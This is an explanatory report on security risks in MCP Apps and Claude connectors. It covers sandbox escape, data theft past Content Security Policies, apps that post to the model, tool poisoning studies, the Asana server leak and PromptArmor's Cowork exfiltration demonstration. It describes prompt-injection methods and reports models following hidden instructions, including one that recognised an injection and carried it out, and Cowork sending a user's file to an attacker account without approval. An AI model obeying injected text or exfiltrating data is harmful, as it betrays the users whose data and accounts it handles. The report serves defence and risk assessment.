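A host receives an app's page before displaying it, so it can search the code for obvious signs of malice, keep a digital fingerprint to detect later changes, and block pages it knows to be harmful. The specification describes these checks but doesn't require any of them. Anthropic's help page says the host "can review HTML content before rendering", which doesn't establish that Claude reviews every page.

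Even a careful review covers only the page itself. The page may load scripts from outside addresses, and whoever controls those addresses can change the scripts after the review. A page can also slow down the user's computer, so the specification advises hosts to limit the resources an app can use.

### Escape from the sandbox

Every host must run apps in a sandboxed iframe. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, this prevents the app from accessing the host's cookies and stored data. When the host is a web page, the required intermediate page adds a second barrier, because browsers stop a page from reading one from a different origin (roughly, a different web address).

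A bug in the browser or in the host's code for handling the app's messages could still let a page escape its sandbox. The rule about the intermediate page doesn't apply to desktop programs, which have to isolate apps in their own way. The Model Context Protocol working group for MCP Apps lists conformance tests as one of its tasks. Without such tests, users have to rely on the host's own claim that it follows the rules.

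### Tool calls without authorisation

An interface can call only its own server's tools, so an Asana board can't post to Slack directly. If a developer has reserved a tool for the model, the host must reject any call to it from the interface.

Developers have to set that restriction themselves, though. Without it, a request from the interface looks the same whether the user clicked a button or the page's code sent it unprompted. The specification allows the host to ask the user to approve such calls but doesn't require it.

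A dishonest developer gains little from this freedom. Asana, for example, already stores its customers' tasks and could delete them without going through Claude. The greater danger is that an outsider gets code into an honest developer's page. In the shop from the earlier example, a customer could type code instead of a name when placing an order. If the developer was careless about displaying names, the owner's browser might run that code, which could then call the shop's refund tool. The developer can reduce this risk by letting only the model issue refunds, since its actions normally need the user's approval.

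### Theft of data

A Content Security Policy tells the browser which addresses a page may load from or send data to. The app's developer declares the addresses, and the host MUST build a policy from them and block all others. The specification's example is a weather dashboard that declares `api.openweathermap.org` for data and `cdn.jsdelivr.net`, a public store of ready-made code, for scripts and other files. The specification's template turns this declaration into the following policy:

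```
default-src 'none';
script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline' https://cdn.jsdelivr.net;
style-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline' https://cdn.jsdelivr.net;
connect-src 'self' https://api.openweathermap.org;
img-src 'self' data: https://cdn.jsdelivr.net;
font-src 'self' https://cdn.jsdelivr.net;
media-src 'self' data: https://cdn.jsdelivr.net;
frame-src 'none';
object-src 'none';
base-uri 'self';
```

The `default-src 'none'` line blocks everything the other lines don't allow. `connect-src` lets the page exchange data with the weather service and its own origin, and `frame-src 'none'` stops it from embedding other websites. If a script in the dashboard tries to send the user's location to `collector.example`, the browser blocks the request. If the developer declares no addresses, the page can't contact the outside world.

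However, the app's maker writes the list of servers the app can contact. A maker who wants to send data to `collector.example` can add it to the list, and the host will normally include it in the policy. The host SHOULD warn users when an app needs outside access and MAY block particular addresses, but few users could judge an unfamiliar address. The policy therefore prevents data theft only "to undeclared servers", as the official overview accurately states.

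A dishonest maker doesn't need to declare an address, because the interface can send any data it has to the maker's own server in an ordinary tool call. The policy therefore mainly protects honest apps from tampering by outsiders, and even that protection is incomplete. The term `'unsafe-inline'` lets the page run code written directly into its HTML. This is convenient for an app that arrives as a single document, but it means the policy wouldn't stop the code in the shop customer's name from running.

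The best protection against an app's maker is to give the app's interface little worth stealing. For example, the interface has to request access to the user's camera, microphone or location, and the host can refuse.

### Deception

The sandbox doesn't stop a page from displaying a false message, such as "Your Claude session has expired. Please enter your password." The specification advises hosts to show clearly where the app ends and their own interface begins.

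The standard lets an app adopt the host's colours and fonts and ask the host to leave out the border around it. These options help apps look tidy, but they would also help a dishonest one pass for part of Claude. The host can refuse to remove the border, and users have no good reason to type their Claude password into an app.

### Apps that write to the model

A model reads instructions and data as the same kind of text and can't always tell them apart, which makes prompt injection possible. Ordinary connectors already carry this risk, since a Slack message or a Box document can contain text written to mislead Claude.

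An embedded interface can also write to the model directly. The host can ask for the user's consent before a `ui/message` request posts in her name, and can show her what a `ui/update-model-context` request has added to the model's context, but neither check is required. Without them, she may not know that the app has written anything, and the model may treat the app's words as hers.

A misled model does the most harm when it can also reach something valuable. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. In one of its examples, a product manager connects an agent to a data warehouse, email and a customer support system, each of which is reasonable by itself. Anyone can write to customer support, the warehouse holds private data, and the agent can send that data out by email. Turning off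 Claude's ability to send email would remove one way to send data out.

Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, tested whether one app could mislead ChatGPT about another. They built an ordinary hotel app and a sightseeing app that secretly posted instructions to the conversation, and published neither. When a user planning a trip to Tokyo asked for hotels, ChatGPT told the hotel app to search in Osaka. In another version, ChatGPT used the hotel app without the user asking it to. Both attacks worked on all six models tested, although one model needed different wording. The results list each model only as vulnerable or not, so they don't show how often the attacks fail.

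The hotel app did nothing wrong, but its developer would probably get the blame. The shared conversation is also hard to give up, because it lets Claude turn Dana's Asana project into a Slack message. Wang and colleagues suggest giving each app a separate context and having the main model check what the app returns. They concede that this wouldn't be a complete defence, since the returned text could mislead the main model too.

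Of the 888 apps in OpenAI's directory in May 2026, 75 used the function that posts messages. Removing the function would break useful apps, such as a language app that asked ChatGPT for a practice sentence after each quiz. The researchers also found undocumented settings that gave a posted message more authority and hid it from the user. They found no outside developer using these settings. They had told OpenAI about the settings, but these still worked when the paper appeared.

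The researchers didn't test Claude, but the same kind of attack is plausible there because MCP Apps offers a similar function and Claude also combines several apps in one conversation. Whether it would work depends on how well the model resists it and which of the optional checks Anthropic has adopted.

### How often attacks succeed

A model reads the description of every tool it can use, so an attacker who controls a server can hide instructions in those descriptions. Researchers call this tool poisoning. It works without an embedded interface, and *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that users typically don't see the full descriptions.

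The most thorough test so far is in Shaikh and Montaruli's *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). They tried 45 attacks on 18 models, running each model in 11 frameworks (toolkits for building AI agents) and directly through OpenAI's programming interface, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of the tests.

However, "success" covers several outcomes. About two thirds of the successful attacks were counted as such because the agent made the attacker's tool call. In 12.1 per cent of successful attacks, a secret was confirmed to have reached the server standing in for the attacker's. Confirmed theft therefore occurred in about 2.8 per cent of all tests (0.229 × 0.121).

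The choice of model affected attack success much more than the choice of framework. Attacks succeeded between 23 and 26 per cent of the time in nine of the frameworks, while the rates for models ranged from 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent for Amazon's Nova Pro. Claude models were not all equally safe, and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified an attack as a prompt injection but carried it out anyway.

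A simple scanner that checked tool descriptions for suspicious text rejected 20 of the 45 attacks, along with 7.2 per cent of 125 harmless descriptions. The researchers sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all of them. The researchers conclude that nobody in the chain takes responsibility for the problem.

These results are encouraging for people who use Anthropic's better models, but Anthropic reports that about 1 per cent of prompt injections succeed despite its defences, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*. At that rate, someone who faced 100 independent attacks would have a 63 per cent chance of falling victim to at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). However, Shaikh and Montaruli tested models in developers' toolkits, not in the Claude app, where a consent prompt might have stopped some of the attacks.

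### How secure MCP servers are

Other researchers have looked for faults in the servers themselves. For *Exposed by Design* (2026), Padilla sent test requests to live servers on the public internet in July 2026. Earlier, Hasan and colleagues analysed source code, Li and Gao examined registry entries, and Zhou and colleagues checked whether servers required a login. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) and Shaikh and Montaruli report some of the figures from those earlier studies.

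| Study | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Code of 1,899 open-source servers | 7.2% had general vulnerabilities |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 entries in six registries | 833 vulnerable servers |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 servers on the internet | 40.55% had no authentication |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report |

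The percentages aren't comparable, because each study looked at different servers and counted different faults. Padilla also found that 91.8 per cent of the tested servers lacked OAuth, the usual standard for signing in through another service. That isn't always a fault, since a server that only reports the weather may not need a login. More worryingly, Padilla found 687 tools that could run commands on the server's machine without access controls.

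About 42 per cent of the servers Padilla confirmed in one round were gone three days later. Many were probably experiments rather than products from companies such as Box or Canva. These studies are therefore a better guide to the risk of adding an unknown server by its address than of using a well-known app from Anthropic's directory, although well-known companies make mistakes too.

### The fault in Asana's server, June 2025

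Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 and on 4 June discovered a bug in it that could have shown one customer's data to another. About 1,000 customers were affected, and the data at risk included tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The bug appears to have been there since the release, so it probably lasted almost five weeks.

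Asana told customers, "This was not a result of a hack or malicious activity on our systems" (UpGuard, 2025). There was no sign that anyone had viewed another company's data. Each user's exposure was limited to what they could reach through the MCP server.

Asana took the server offline and fixed the code. It notified customers on 16 June, twelve days after finding the bug. Until then, its public status notice, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the outage only as maintenance. The server returned on 17 June. Asana made customers reconnect manually so that they could decide when to use it again, and offered them logs of their users' activity. It didn't publish details of the coding error.

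The January app didn't exist yet, but none of the defences in MCP Apps would have prevented this leak, because the fault lay in how Asana's server separated its customers. A sandbox would still have displayed the wrong company's tasks, and a user who approved a search could not have known what it would return. Only Asana could have prevented it, by checking every request against the customer's own account.

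Asana also asked customers to delete any data that belonged to someone else, which would have included copies in old AI conversations.

### The weakness in Cowork, January 2026

Two days after Anthropic released Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Cowork leak a user's files. In the demonstration, described in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and a file from the internet. Claude followed the instructions hidden in the file and sent a loan document to an Anthropic account that stood in for the attacker's, without asking the user for approval.

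Cowork's virtual machine can contact very few internet addresses. One of them belonged to Anthropic's service for developers, which accepts file uploads. The machine checked the address but not whose account would receive the file.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for the main demonstration. Claude Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting such attacks, also leaked data in a separate test. PromptArmor sells security monitoring for AI products, so it benefits from such publicity, but it published its steps and results in detail. It didn't report any real thefts.

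The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude's ordinary chat before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged it but did not fix it. After the demonstration, Anthropic again acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files, according to Apostol's 16 January report, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026).

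At launch, Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and watch for suspicious actions. Willison objected that this was unfair to people who aren't programmers, and he was right. The user in the demonstration saw nothing unusual in the document and had no approval prompt to refuse.

MCP Apps would have been little help here either, because the attack didn't involve an embedded interface. Its Content Security Policy works like Cowork's list of permitted addresses and has the same weakness. For example, if an app may contact a large file-storage service, the policy allows uploads to a thief's account there as well as the user's. A consent prompt before the upload could have stopped the theft if the user had read it.

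### Approvals and standing permissions

Standing permissions remove the consent prompt. Cornelißen thinks these permissions are worth revisiting now that Claude can edit project plans and customer data directly. Anthropic advises people to grant them only for tools they would trust to run unsupervised.

If Claude asked permission for every small action, most people would soon click "yes" without reading the request. A sensible compromise is to give Claude permanent permission to read but have it ask before sending, changing or deleting anything. A document Claude reads can still contain a prompt injection, but the user then has a chance to stop any harmful action that follows.

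Claude's Research mode, which investigates a question across many sources, is an exception because it can use connector tools without asking again. When people use it with connectors they added by address, Anthropic recommends switching off every tool that can change something.

### Switching off tools or the interface

Switching off a tool is safer than relying on a prompt, because Claude can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. Users can do this from the chat's tools menu, and owners can do it for a whole organisation.

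Owners can also disable only the interface. That would stop an embedded page from posting messages, adding to the model context or imitating Claude. It wouldn't stop poisoned tool descriptions or hidden instructions in a document, which reach the model through the ordinary connector, and it would remove useful checks, such as the preview in which Dana spotted the wrong Sam. For an app from a trusted company, it is probably better to keep the interface and switch off the riskiest tools.

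Companies can also control access through the connected app. An Asana administrator can block a particular AI product from connecting to the company's account, whatever employees have chosen in Claude.

### Access that arrives automatically

When Anthropic released the fuller views in November, it gave them automatically to organisations that had approved all of a connector's tools. This gave Claude no new permissions, but an administrator who had approved a text-only connector in 2025 might not expect employees to edit live project plans through it. Cornelißen recommends that administrators review their old approvals.

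They can also connect some apps centrally, so employees are already signed in when they first use Claude. One version, still in beta, gives every role in the organisation access by default.

Some connectors that organisations add themselves use a single shared key instead of individual logins. Claude then has the same access whoever is asking. If the key can open the salary records, every employee who uses the connector can see them through Claude, so the company should choose a key with very limited access.

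### What Anthropic's review covers

Interactive apps in Anthropic's directory have to meet extra design, security and testing requirements. Connectors that users add by address don't go through this review. Anthropic tells people to connect only to servers they trust and to report malicious ones.

A connector can carry a listed service's name without having been reviewed. Custom connectors normally have a "Custom" label, but if a connector's address belongs to the same domain as a listed service, Claude shows that service's name and branding instead. Anthropic gives the example of Workato, an automation company whose customers have their own workspace addresses. An employee could easily mistake a colleague's home-made server for Workato's official one.

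A server can also change after people have come to trust it, which security researchers call a "rug pull". Anthropic warns users that developers may change a tool's behaviour unexpectedly. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about OpenAI's review. Some apps generate their messages to the model only when someone uses them, with text from the developer's server. Reviewers can't read those messages in advance, so they are more likely to catch a careless developer than a patient attacker.

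Anthropic says that "in-chat views" run in sandboxed iframes with strict Content Security Policies, but its help page doesn't describe the protections around the full websites that some apps have opened inside Claude since November.

### What an app learns, and how long anyone keeps it

Cornelißen found in November 2026 that neither Anthropic's announcement nor its help pages explain what information about the conversation an embedded app receives, or how long anyone keeps the data the app displays. For data storage and AI training, the help centre refers readers to Anthropic's general privacy policy.

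Under the MCP Apps specification, an app's interface gets the tool's input and result and some details about the user's settings and device, but the specification doesn't provide for sending it the whole conversation. When the interface posts a message to the chat, the host returns only an empty confirmation, not Claude's answer.

Parts of the conversation can still reach the app, because Claude writes the tool's input. For example, a user might tell Claude that a colleague is about to be dismissed, then ask for an Asana project to hand over his work. Claude might mention the dismissal in the project's description, and Asana would then have that information even though the user never typed it there. She can catch this in the preview, but with a search she may never see the exact words Claude sends.

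If a user deletes the chat, Asana will presumably still have the project. A company that handles confidential information therefore has to ask both Anthropic and the app's developer how long each keeps it.
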